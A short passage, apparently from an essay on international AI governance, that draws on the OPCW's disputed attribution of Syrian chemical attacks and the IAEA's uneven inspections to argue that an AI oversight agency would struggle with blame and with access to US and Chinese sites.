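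The OPCW ran into more serious trouble when it began to assign blame. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and Russia rejected their conclusions as political. An AI agency would probably run into the same trouble if it moved from reporting what a model can do to saying which government had released it.

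Equal treatment would be hardest to achieve with the states that have the most advanced AI, where it matters most. The IAEA has spent most of its effort on states without nuclear weapons, while the states that have them decide which of their sites it may see. An AI agency that followed this pattern would inspect sites in Brazil, but would see those in California and Shanghai only if the United States and China offered them for inspection.
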